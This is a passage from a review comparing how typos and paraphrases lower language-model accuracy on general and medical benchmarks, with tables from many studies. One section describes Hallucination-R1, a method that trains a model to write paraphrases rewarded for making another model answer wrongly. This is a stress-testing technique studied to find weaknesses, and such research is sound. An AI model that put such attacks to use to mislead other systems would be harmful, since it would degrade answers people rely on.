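| Generated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Passed the entailment filter | 890 | 886 | 1,776 |
| Accepted by the language-model judges | 878 | 875 | 1,753 |
| Accepted after the clinician's second look | 883 | 878 | 1,761 |

The clinician restored 8 of the 23 rewordings that the judges had rejected and rejected none that they had accepted. This is the most careful meaning check in the clinical studies described so far, though it relies on one person's opinion. It may also have made the test too easy. The clinician did not review the 224 rewordings that failed the entailment filter, and some of those may have been sound paraphrases whose wording differed more from the original. The researchers also regenerated a rewording for being too similar to another version only when the overlap exceeded 0.92 out of 1, so near copies could remain.

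Three measures of sensitivity were used. Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity is the share of a question's rewordings that change the model's answer, averaged over questions. Confidence variation is the average change in the probability the model assigns to its chosen option. Worst-case instability is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one version and wrong in another.

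The 16 models, seven general and nine adapted to medicine, were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The average flip rate ranged from 7% to 16% on DiagnosisQA and from 7% to 17% on MedQA. Worst-case instability was much higher, at 18% to 34% on DiagnosisQA and 15% to 37% on MedQA. Reframing the question and replacing clinical language with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice generally mattered less.

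The table shows MedQA results for four general models, each followed by its medical counterpart.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Flip rate | Worst-case instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| MedQwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 13% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 Biomedical 8B | 72% | 15% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| MedLLaMA 3 8B | 51% | 16% | 29% |
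| Mistral 7B | 38% | 15% | 27% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36% | 14% | 28% |

Medical training did not reliably make models steadier. Qwen 3 Biomedical had both the highest accuracy on the original MedQA questions and the highest worst-case instability of all 16 models. The medical model had the higher flip rate in six of seven matched pairs on MedQA, but in only three on DiagnosisQA. Only one of the 14 differences, for MedQwen 2.5 7B on MedQA, was statistically significant, and 14 independent tests at the 5% level would have about an even chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

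Models' confidence was a poor indicator of how stable their answers were. Confidence changed by only 4 to 9 percentage points on average, and it did not consistently change more in models whose answers changed more often. Qwen 2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90% on MedQA but got only 40% of the questions right.

Some of the measured sensitivity came from compression. Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory, then repeated the test on eight of them at full precision. For Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, compression raised the flip rate from 3% to 7% and worst-case instability from 12% to 20%. Worst-case instability rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The models also had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models that do reason first. The study included no misspelled questions, so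 it can't show whether rewording affects the models more than typos do.

### Who writes the paraphrases

Two questions with the same meaning can still differ in difficulty, and much depends on how researchers reword them. Large studies mostly use language models to do this. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* calls manual paraphrasing infeasible for its nearly 54,000 questions.

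A model asked to paraphrase a question may also tidy it. In the study just mentioned, the instructions to GPT-4o mini included completing any sentence fragments "in a natural way". *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how AI rewriting changed the perplexity of personal stories, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. Perplexity fell by 4.5% after rewriting by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.4% for Claude Sonnet and 22.6% for GPT-5.4. If models also answer questions more accurately when the text is more predictable, machine paraphrases will understate how much real rewording lowers accuracy. That link is plausible but unproven here, and exam questions need less tidying than personal stories do.

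Paraphrasing a question can help a model answer it. Faghih and colleagues found many cases in which a model answered a paraphrase correctly after getting the original wrong. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing MMLU questions lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 1.2 points when the researchers controlled the type of rewording and by 2.3 points when they did not. The smaller Gemma 3 4B gained 0.7 points in both cases.

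In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors. In the final stage of training, a paraphrase earned a reward only if a judge, DeepSeek-V3, decided that it kept the meaning and Qwen2.5-3B then answered it wrongly. The reward was larger if the paraphrase differed from others of the same question.

Each model was tested on paraphrases of factual questions that it had first answered correctly. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B failed on 48% of these questions when given one paraphrase of each, and failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 87% of them. The figures for GPT-5 were 6% and 15%. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they greatly overstate ordinary risk, partly because they leave out the questions that a model first got wrong.

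The untrained paraphrasers in this study do not fairly represent ordinary rewording either. Yu and colleagues gave them the same prompt as the trained model, which asked for paraphrases that "expose weaknesses" and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. With a single paraphrase, untrained DeepSeek-V3 caused Qwen2.5-7B to fail on 51% of questions, compared with 46% for the trained model. Much of the effect may therefore come from the prompt.

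Searching for paraphrases that produce wrong answers also makes the meaning check less reliable, because changing the question is an easy way to get a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the trained model's paraphrases, while human reviewers accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. The difference could be due to chance in so small a sample. If it is real, about 4 in every 100 paraphrases changed the meaning and still passed. That can't explain a failure rate of 48%, but it could explain much of GPT-5's 6%. Having people review the specific paraphrases that led to errors would help. *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) took a step toward this by using human evaluation to look for links between wrong answers and nuances of the paraphrases.

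People who reword a medical question may leave out a drug, add a worry, use a term loosely and misspell a word, all in the same message. This makes human-written questions the most realistic test, but also the hardest to check for unchanged meaning. If the man with the cough forgets to mention lisinopril, he has asked a different question. Alkaeed and colleagues list a comparison with human-written paraphrases as future work.

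### Typos can change the meaning too

Morris and colleagues note that misspelling a question preserves its meaning only as long as readers can correct the error. In medicine, some misspellings produce another valid term. Changing one letter turns "dysphagia" (difficulty swallowing) into "dysphasia" (difficulty with language). It also turns Lodine, a brand name for the painkiller etodolac, into iodine, which matters if the question is about an allergy. Deleting the "c" from "mcg" changes micrograms to milligrams, a thousandfold increase, and dropping the decimal point from "1.0 mg" gives "10 mg".

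Context often reveals the mistake. A clinician who reads "100 mg of levothyroxine" will probably realise that the writer meant micrograms. But if nothing else in the question indicates the intended word, a model that reads the text literally has not made an error, even though its answer will not match the answer key.

Tran tested whether the edits in the perturber toolkit preserve meaning by having Llama 3.3 70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every pair with changes to formatting, surface conventions (such as the style of quotation marks) or padding at the ends of the text. It did so for 74% of pairs with word-level edits and 15% of pairs with edits designed to change the content, which served as a control. Tran also measured how much each edit altered the text, since a judge could score well simply by approving near copies.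 The tests revealed two faults in the software, which Tran corrected.

The 74% covers the whole word-level family, which includes synonyms and word deletions as well as typos, so it does not show how often typos alone change the meaning. The tests also used only six source texts, and the judge was fallible. It accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

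The toolkit also includes typos that produce a real but wrong word. In general science questions, these changed about 50 of each model's 1,172 answers but barely affected accuracy. One typo turned "Which of the following" into "Which off the following", which no reader would misunderstand. Changing "dysphagia" to "dysphasia" is the same type of edit, but it changes the clinical meaning, so the type of edit alone doesn't show whether a question still means the same.

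A study that checks whether its paraphrases preserve a question's meaning, but doesn't check its typos, will tend to overstate the drop in accuracy caused by typos. Subtracting that drop from the paraphrase drop then gives too low a figure. Researchers could avoid the problem by not misspelling drug names, numbers and units. This would keep the answer key valid but exclude the errors most dangerous to patients.

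## Which costs more on general question-answering tests?

Romanou and colleagues at Meta and two universities tested typos and paraphrases on the same questions. They released their test suite, Brittlebench, in March 2026 and revised it in October. It uses six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and six open Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

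The perturbations fall into four groups:

- word-level changes: typos, deleted function words such as "of", extra spaces, and split or merged words
- padding: quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at the start and end of the prompt
- augmentation: an added persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrasing: GPT-4o rewords the question with new vocabulary, with a new sentence structure, or freely

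Romanou and colleagues checked both typos and paraphrases for changes in meaning, which many studies do not. They counted a change as harmless if the original answer was still correct and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. They used GPT-5 to apply this test to 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, or merged or split words, and it found only five failures. One type of failure came from breaking up phrases such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. Three annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. This check is looser because a paraphrase can read well and still change the answer.

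The main results give the accuracy drop for each group in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Six open models (range) | 7.08 to 9.42 | 5.41 to 21.61 | 0.79 to 14.78 | 0 to 1.18 |

### Typos on their own

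Each figure is the drop from the most damaging perturbation in its group, so the first and last columns don't directly compare typos with paraphrases. For Claude, the most damaging word-level change was inserting runs of extra spaces, which lowered its score by 6.49 points. Deleting function words lowered it by 4.56 points, and typos by 4.28.

The appendices list each perturbation separately, so paraphrases can be compared with typos alone. For each model, the table below uses whichever of the three kinds of paraphrase caused the largest drop in accuracy, so it shows the worst case for rewording. A negative drop is a gain in accuracy.

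| Model | Original accuracy | Drop from typos | Drop from worst paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 4.28 | 0.38 | −3.90 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 5.66 | −3.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 0.49 | −7.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 0.60 | −7.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 1.18 | −8.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 0.88 | −6.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | −1.92 | −9.00 |
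| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.32 | −1.78 | −11.10 |

Typos lowered every model's score more than paraphrases did. This was also true of all six open models when the prompt included worked examples, with the difference ranging from 1.60 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 16.78 points for Qwen3 32B.

The result is less certain for GPT-5 than for Claude. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to see how much the average drops depended on the choice of tests. For Claude, the 95% intervals were 4.22 to 10.12 points for word-level changes and 0 to 1.49 for paraphrases. For GPT-5, they were 4.08 to 17.22 and 0.69 to 12.35, which overlap widely. The overlap does not rule out a consistent gap, because each interval describes one drop separately, but the width of GPT-5's intervals shows that its losses varied greatly between benchmarks.

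Almost every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude, and adding a persona lowered it by 4.01. Much of GPT-5's 5.66-point drop on reworded questions is therefore probably not specific to rewording. The gap between rewording and typos is less affected, because typos would presumably cause the same general loss.

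The biggest limitation is the amount of misspelling. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so the 24-word lisinopril question would have about 12 misspelled words. GPT-4o's paraphrases, by contrast, were fluent and correctly spelled. Romanou and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as typos increased, so a lower rate would have produced a smaller gap. Even at the default rate, typos lowered Claude's score by only about 2 points on MMLU, the benchmark that includes the medical subjects.

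Typos and paraphrases changed the ranking of the six open models to a similar degree, even though paraphrases lowered accuracy less. The average rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means no change, was 0.82 for typos and between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step before answering questions with typos, deleted function words or extra spaces. Without this reasoning, these changes lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, they lowered accuracy from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. Reasoning raised accuracy on both the original and altered questions, but reduced the loss by only about a seventh.

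Claude's accuracy on the original questions was 92% in this test and 79% in the main results, where the same three changes lowered it by an average of 5.1 points. The figure is likely higher here because this analysis left out questions for which the software could not extract an answer from Claude's output, and because it appears to pool all the questions, which gives a large benchmark such as MMLU more weight than a small one. If the exclusions explain much of the difference, some of the loss in the main results came from answers the software could not read rather than wrong answers. The reasoning test included no paraphrases, so it can't show whether reasoning narrows the gap between the two effects.

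### How much of the variation comes from wording?

The other main result in Brittlebench comes from dividing the variation in a model's correctness into a part due to the question and a part due to its wording. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, then:

total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The second part is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. Romanou and colleagues call its share of the total "brittleness". Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones.

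Brittleness is the share of the total variance in correctness that comes from altering the questions, so a brittleness of one half doesn't mean that half the answers change. Suppose a model always gets 80% of questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the remaining 10% right in half their versions. The total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the part due to the altered versions is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so brittleness is about 20%. If the model improves and always gets the questions it used to fail right, the part due to the altered versions stays the same, but total variance falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and brittleness rises to 53%. This helps explain why brittleness exceeded one half on MMLU, where many models already do well. Romanou and colleagues also attribute that result to saturation. The measure combines all four groups of perturbations, so we can't use it to tell whether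 typos or paraphrases matter more.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

In February 2026, Kostić and colleagues reported much larger losses from rewording. They tested 23 models, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters where the size is public, on two kinds of paraphrase. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the second, software analysed each sentence's grammar and chose a suitable change, such as from active to passive, and Llama then rewrote the sentence.

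On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 80.0% on the original questions and lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with changed sentence structure. The loss from synonyms was highly significant for all 23 models except Gemma 3 270M, which scored only 13% on the original questions.

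These figures may overstate the effect of rewording questions, because synonym substitution also changed the answer options. In the Maslow question described earlier, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong options became "Equilibrium regulation", "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit". The changed-structure version kept all four original options. Kostić and colleagues had told the rewriting model to preserve specialist terms, but it failed to do so in their published example.

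Such substitutions would have to spoil about 11% of the questions to explain the whole 6.08-point difference between the two kinds of rewording. This estimate assumes that a model normally gets 80% of questions right but can only guess, with a 25% chance of being correct, once a technical term is gone, so each 1% of questions spoiled lowers accuracy by 0.55 points. Spoiling 11% seems possible on a benchmark full of technical terms, though a model could still do better than guessing on many damaged questions. Kostić and colleagues do not report how many terms were damaged.

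Their other two tests support the objection. In SQuAD, a reading test, the model finds the answer in a passage, and the rewriting model had to leave that answer unchanged. The score measures overlap with the correct answer. Synonyms lowered it by 3.38 points, and changes to sentence structure lowered it by 2.72. Most of the difference between the two kinds of rewriting disappeared when the answer had to stay unchanged.

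The third test, AMEGA, is clinical. Physicians wrote its 20 cases, which have 135 open-ended questions and so no answer options that rewording could damage. A language model grades the answers against 1,337 criteria drawn from clinical guidelines. Out of a maximum of 50 points, models lost an average of 1.25 (2.5%) with synonyms and 0.54 (1.1%) with changed sentence structure. The loss from synonyms was statistically significant for nine of the 23 models, and six models lost more from changed sentence structure than from synonyms. AMEGA is small, so modest effects in individual models could go undetected, but the average losses were far smaller than on MMLU.

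Larger models lost more from synonyms than smaller ones on MMLU (the correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.84), but less on SQuAD and AMEGA. Synonyms that damage technical terms would produce this pattern, because a strong model that knows Maslow's theory may miss a question once the name is gone, while a weak model would have been guessing anyway. But larger models may also remember more of MMLU's original wording, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

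Kostić and colleagues did not test typos, so their study can't show how the effects of paraphrases and typos compare. It does show that some kinds of paraphrase lower scores much more than others.

### Second-language English against typos

*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change and found a large effect in the opposite direction from Brittlebench. The study used one program to rewrite questions as beginning English learners with eight different first languages might phrase them, and another to add typos to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. The table gives the accuracy drops on MMLU. The second-language figure is an average over the eight first languages.

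| Model | Original accuracy | Typos, 10% | Typos, 40% | Typos, 70% | Second-language English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 20.6 |

Even typos in 70% of the words lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy less than a third as much as second-language rewriting did. The Llama figures look doubtful. Llama's original accuracy is identical to Qwen's, and a 10% typo rate apparently lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points on standard English but by only about one point when added to the second-language versions. An incorrect original score for Llama would explain both.

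Second-language rewriting also lowered scores more than typos did on two other tests with fixed answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewriting lowered scores by about 19 to 22 points, while typos at the 70% rate lowered them by about 5 to 7 points for the strongest models and 18 to 19 for the weakest. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, scores fell by about 10 to 12 points with rewriting and about 3 with typos.

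But these rewrites mix paraphrasing with errors. They simplify the grammar and change the word order, but they also drop articles and use verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Liu and colleagues relied on the rewriting software to preserve the meaning, and the GSM8K results suggest that it may sometimes have failed. Strong models coped with typos far better than weak ones, yet all four lost about the same amount from rewriting. That would make sense if some rewritten problems were missing information needed to solve them, since no model could then answer correctly. The drop is therefore better evidence about this rewriting software than about rewording in general.

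The order reversed on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as avoiding commas. Typos at the 70% rate lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.5 points, compared with 14.1 for rewriting. DeepSeek's score fell by 19.2 points with typos and 0.6 with rewriting. One likely reason is that an instruction may depend on a single word, which a misspelling can hide.

Results on the two tests of open-ended answers were mixed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score more than heavy typos did, but the other three models lost more from typos. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, GPT-5.2 lost 6.4 points from rewriting and less than 1 from typos. Only Llama lost more from typos on that test.

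Real users may write in second-language English and make typos at the same time. When questions had both, with typos in 70% of the words, GPT-5.2 lost 19.7 points on MMLU, close to the 20.2-point sum of the two separate losses. Llama lost 26.9 points, less than its 39.7-point sum, though its doubtful original score affects this comparison too.

### How many typos, and what kind

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how the typo rate affects accuracy. It tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions with 10%, 30% or 50% of the words misspelled. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 1.6, 3.9 and 6.1 points respectively, so each additional 10% of words misspelled lowered accuracy by a little over one point.

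The paraphrase results can be roughly compared with these typo figures, although they come from different models. In Kostić and colleagues' test, changing the sentence structure lowered scores by 1.64 points, about as much as misspelling one word in ten did here. Using synonyms lowered them by 7.72 points, more than misspelling half the words did. GPT-4o's paraphrases in Brittlebench lowered the open models' scores by at most 1.18 points, less than the lowest typo rate did here.

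The kind of error also matters. In Kodavali and Singh's tests, doubling a letter in half the words lowered MMLU scores by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 5.4 for removing a letter and 6.1 for general typos. Results on harder benchmarks were less consistent. There was no clear trend on GPQA, where several models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 2 2B rose from 7% on the original questions to 22% with typos. A fault in the original run seems far more likely than robustness, which is how Kodavali and Singh describe the result.

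Realistic typos also do less damage than random ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduced MulTypo, the program that Liu and colleagues later used. MulTypo is more likely to alter longer words and never changes numbers or a word's first letter. Its wrong letters usually come from neighbouring keys, and it swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. English-speaking judges found its typos natural in 10 of 15 sentences on average, compared with about 5 of 15 for typos made without regard to the keyboard.

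With 70% of words misspelled, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8% on mathematics with MulTypo's errors and 12.0% with random ones. With 10% misspelled, the gap was narrower, at 53.8% and 46.9%. The researchers suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in training. Studies that use random typos will therefore tend to overstate how much real users' misspellings reduce accuracy.

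English was among the least affected of the eight languages compared. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. The Gemma models improved by 2% in English, probably by chance.

Other recent tests with modest amounts of misspelling also found fairly small losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered six models' scores on French questions by between 0.89 and 4.02 points at the higher of its two typo rates. In Tran's test on ARC, which left the answer options unchanged, realistic typos lowered scores by 2.30 points and extra spaces by only 0.34.

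Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found much larger losses at a low typo rate. They changed one letter in 10% of words across four tests of reading, common sense and mathematics. Replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points, and swapping two letters lowered it by 5.0. Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models, so the extra length did not cause the losses.

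The size of these losses should be treated with caution for two reasons. On GSM8K, altered numbers accounted for most of the failures, and if a typo changes a digit, the original answer may no longer be correct. The losses also varied widely within the paper. In the main test, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 18 points, but in a separate experiment with 500 GSM8K problems, the same kind of error at the same rate lowered it by only 5.

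### Why the results disagree

Llama 3.1 8B appears in four of these studies, which makes it easier to see how much the results depend on the method.

| Change | Test | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, including in the answer options (Kostić and colleagues) | MMLU | 8.1 |
| Changed sentence structure (Kostić and colleagues) | MMLU | 2.3 |
| Typos in 10%, 30% and 50% of words (Kodavali and Singh) | MMLU | 1.8, 4.6 and 7.1 |
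| Typos in about half of words (Romanou and colleagues) | Six benchmarks | 9.3 |
| New vocabulary, written by GPT-4o (Romanou and colleagues) | Six benchmarks | −2.7 |
| Neighbouring-key typos in 10% of words (Zhu and colleagues) | Four benchmarks | 14.6 |

Rewording lowers this model's score either much more or much less than misspelling does, depending on which rows are compared. The original scores ranged from 43% on the six benchmarks in Brittlebench to 70% on the four used by Zhu and colleagues, so small differences between rows mean little.

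One kind of new vocabulary lowered scores by 8.1 points in one study, while the other kind raised them by 2.7 in the other study. Changing the answer options is one likely cause of the difference. Kodavali and Singh showed how much models depend on the text of the correct option. When they replaced it with "None of These", Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68% to 15%. That is a much harsher change than using a synonym, but both remove the phrase that the model would normally recognise.

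The model that wrote the paraphrases also differed. Kostić and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B swap words for synonyms, which can produce awkward phrases like "Objective-establishing". GPT-4o could write more naturally, and Romanou and colleagues note that a model's paraphrase may standardise the language and make the question easier. Testing Kostić and colleagues' reworded questions with the original answer options would show how much of the 8.1 points came from rewording the options rather than the questions.

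Awkward wording does not explain every failure, though. Yu and colleagues found that paraphrases that caused wrong answers largely overlapped in length and grammatical complexity with those that did not. A researcher therefore can't screen out the difficult paraphrases by removing the longest or most complicated ones.

The effect of word-level changes depends on the task, because some answers require exact text. Romanou and colleagues also tested HumanEval, in which models write short computer programs. The changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models often copied broken words, such as "numbe r" for "number", into their programs, which failed to run. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood the task. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, the same changes lowered Qwen's score by 15 points and Llama's by only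 3.

Results also differ on whether reasoning helps. It slightly reduced Claude's losses in Brittlebench, but Zhu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with high reasoning effort and 9.3 without reasoning. They tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions from each benchmark, so the difference amounts to about 20 questions out of 400. The two studies also used different models and tests. Together, they suggest that reasoning doesn't reliably protect against typos, but they provide only weak evidence that it increases the losses typos cause.

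*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) came closest to a test that varies both paraphrasing and misspelling. The study applied each at five levels of severity to 100 school mathematics problems, checked that every altered problem kept its meaning, and sorted the results by how much of the text had changed. The stronger of the four models handled both kinds of change well. However, the levels were set separately for paraphrases and misspellings, so the same level does not represent the same severity for both, and 100 problems are too few to detect a gap of a few points.

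None of these studies compares typos with paraphrases on a model released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.2 is the newest model tested on both misspelled and reworded questions, and its reworded questions were in beginners' English. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but its perturbations include missing conditions, invalid premises and conflicting evidence, which change the problem. Newer models may well handle both typos and paraphrases better, but that would not show which still lowers scores more.

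## Which costs more in medicine and other expert fields?

At least five studies have tested both rewording and misspelling on medical questions, and they disagree about which does more harm. Three from 2024 suggest that rewording does, while two from 2025 and October 2026 mostly suggest that typos do. The studies tested different models, but differences in how many words were misspelled, and which ones, probably explain more of the disagreement.

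### A chatbot for health workers

*Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots* (Kumar, Reddy and Reddy, 2025), the largest comparison, tested a chatbot for India's community health workers. It began with 509 questions that public-health specialists had written from government training manuals, on subjects such as pregnancy and child health. One was about when a pregnant woman should make her fourth clinic visit (the answer is after 36 weeks).

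The chatbot uses search software to find the manual pages closest in meaning to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from those pages. The researchers told the model to answer only if the pages contained the answer, and otherwise to give a standard refusal and ask the user to rephrase.

They produced 48,828 altered questions. Letter errors (an added, missing, swapped or neighbouring-key letter) affected from 1% to 100% of the words. Other versions replaced words with sound-alikes or misspelled only one medical term. GPT-4o also paraphrased each question, for example turning "What are the symptoms of anemia during pregnancy?" into "How can I identify if a pregnant woman has anemia?"

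The table shows how much more often each model refused to answer, apparently in percentage points. The first column averages the four kinds of letter error.

| Model | Letter errors | One misspelled medical term | Sound-alikes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 9 | 27 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14 | 8 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 9 | 24 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 8 | 22 | 2 |

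Letter errors caused more refusals than paraphrases in all five models, by about 9 to 13 percentage points. The comparison is uneven because the letter-error figures include questions in which almost every word was misspelled. A single misspelled medical term, which is closer to what a hurried health worker might type, also caused more refusals than paraphrasing in every model. However, the difference for GPT-4o-mini was only one point, or about five of the 506 paraphrases, and could easily be chance.

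The extra refusals with letter errors probably came from the language model, which often received the right page but failed to match it to the misspelled question. The search step doesn't explain them, because the share of questions for which it found the right page fell by similar amounts, by 4 to 7 points with letter errors and by 5 with paraphrases.

When the models answered, neither paraphrasing nor letter errors consistently lowered scores more than the other. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with the specialists' answer. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.73 on the original questions, 0.72 to 0.74 with letter errors and 0.71 with paraphrases. Mistral 7B's average did not fall with paraphrasing and fell by 0.01 to 0.03 with letter errors. These averages exclude refusals, so they probably leave out the questions that letter errors damaged most and understate the effect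 of those errors.

GPT-4o-mini's answers also changed slightly more when questions were paraphrased than when they were misspelled. Some of this change is reasonable, because a health worker who asks how to identify anaemia may need a different answer from one who asks for a list of symptoms. The automatic scores may also exaggerate the changes. A medical expert who reviewed 150 altered questions rated GPT-4o-mini's consistency at 0.92, while Gemini rated it at 0.86.

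### Questions about a table of cancer trials

The October 2026 study matches the two kinds of change more closely, because most of its edits affect about one term per question. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets clinicians use plain English to question a table of 159 trial records on immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. One question asks for trials of CTLA-4 drugs in non-small-cell lung cancer that began in 2018 or later. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, turns each question into a database query, and the answer counts as correct only if the query returns exactly the expected result.

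The researchers took 300 questions and applied each change wherever it fitted. The reference answer stayed the same.

| Change | Drop in points | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in a clinical term | 5.9 | 61.0% | 55.1% | 187 |
| No capital letters | 0.3 | 62.0% | 61.7% | 300 |
| Drug's brand name instead of its generic name | 0.0 | 61.6% | 61.6% | 86 |
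| Shorthand for a class of drugs | 0.0 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 81 |
| Abbreviated name of a disease | −1.3 | 59.2% | 60.5% | 76 |

The 5.9-point drop is a net loss of 11 questions, while the apparent gain from abbreviations is one question. A net loss of 11 is significant by McNemar's test if no more than 31 questions switched between right and wrong in either direction. That seems likely, since 31 would be a sixth of the set.

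The study compares renaming a term with misspelling it, since none of these edits rewrites a sentence. The system's design also makes renamed terms easier to match. Before the model writes a query, software compares the terms in the question with the values stored in the table. It tries exact matches, then matches that ignore case and spacing, then a list of known aliases, and finally approximate spellings with a similarity of at least 0.86 out of 1. An alias list can handle a brand name or an abbreviation perfectly, but one wrong letter in a short name may push its similarity below the threshold.

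Some of the robustness to renaming may therefore come from the list rather than the language model. Running the altered questions without the list would show how much. Even so, this is the best evidence from a recent model that a single typo can reduce performance more than a change of vocabulary does.

### Three tests from 2024

*RAmBLA* (Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2024) used yes-or-no questions based on the titles of biomedical papers and gave the models each paper's abstract without its conclusion. GPT-4 paraphrased the questions. For typos, a program replaced three random characters in the prompt. The score was F1, which falls when a model fails to give a particular answer where it is correct or gives that answer where it is wrong.

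Paraphrasing lowered F1 by 1.7 points for GPT-4, 1.2 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for Llama 2 7B and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. Typos lowered GPT-4's score by 0.5 points and did not lower the other models' scores. Paraphrasing therefore did more harm than typos in all four models, but this barely tested misspelling, because the prompt contained a whole abstract as well as the question, and all three wrong characters could easily fall outside the question. Bolton and colleagues concluded that the models were robust to both changes.

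*Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that rewording lowers accuracy more than typos do. Its MedGuard benchmark includes 100 MedQA questions in lay language, which an expert checked, and 100 with one to four typos each. GPT-4's accuracy fell significantly with lay wording but not with typos. Doctors and senior medical students also answered a sample of 20 questions of each type. They did better than the models on the lay versions, so the rewording had not made the questions unanswerable.

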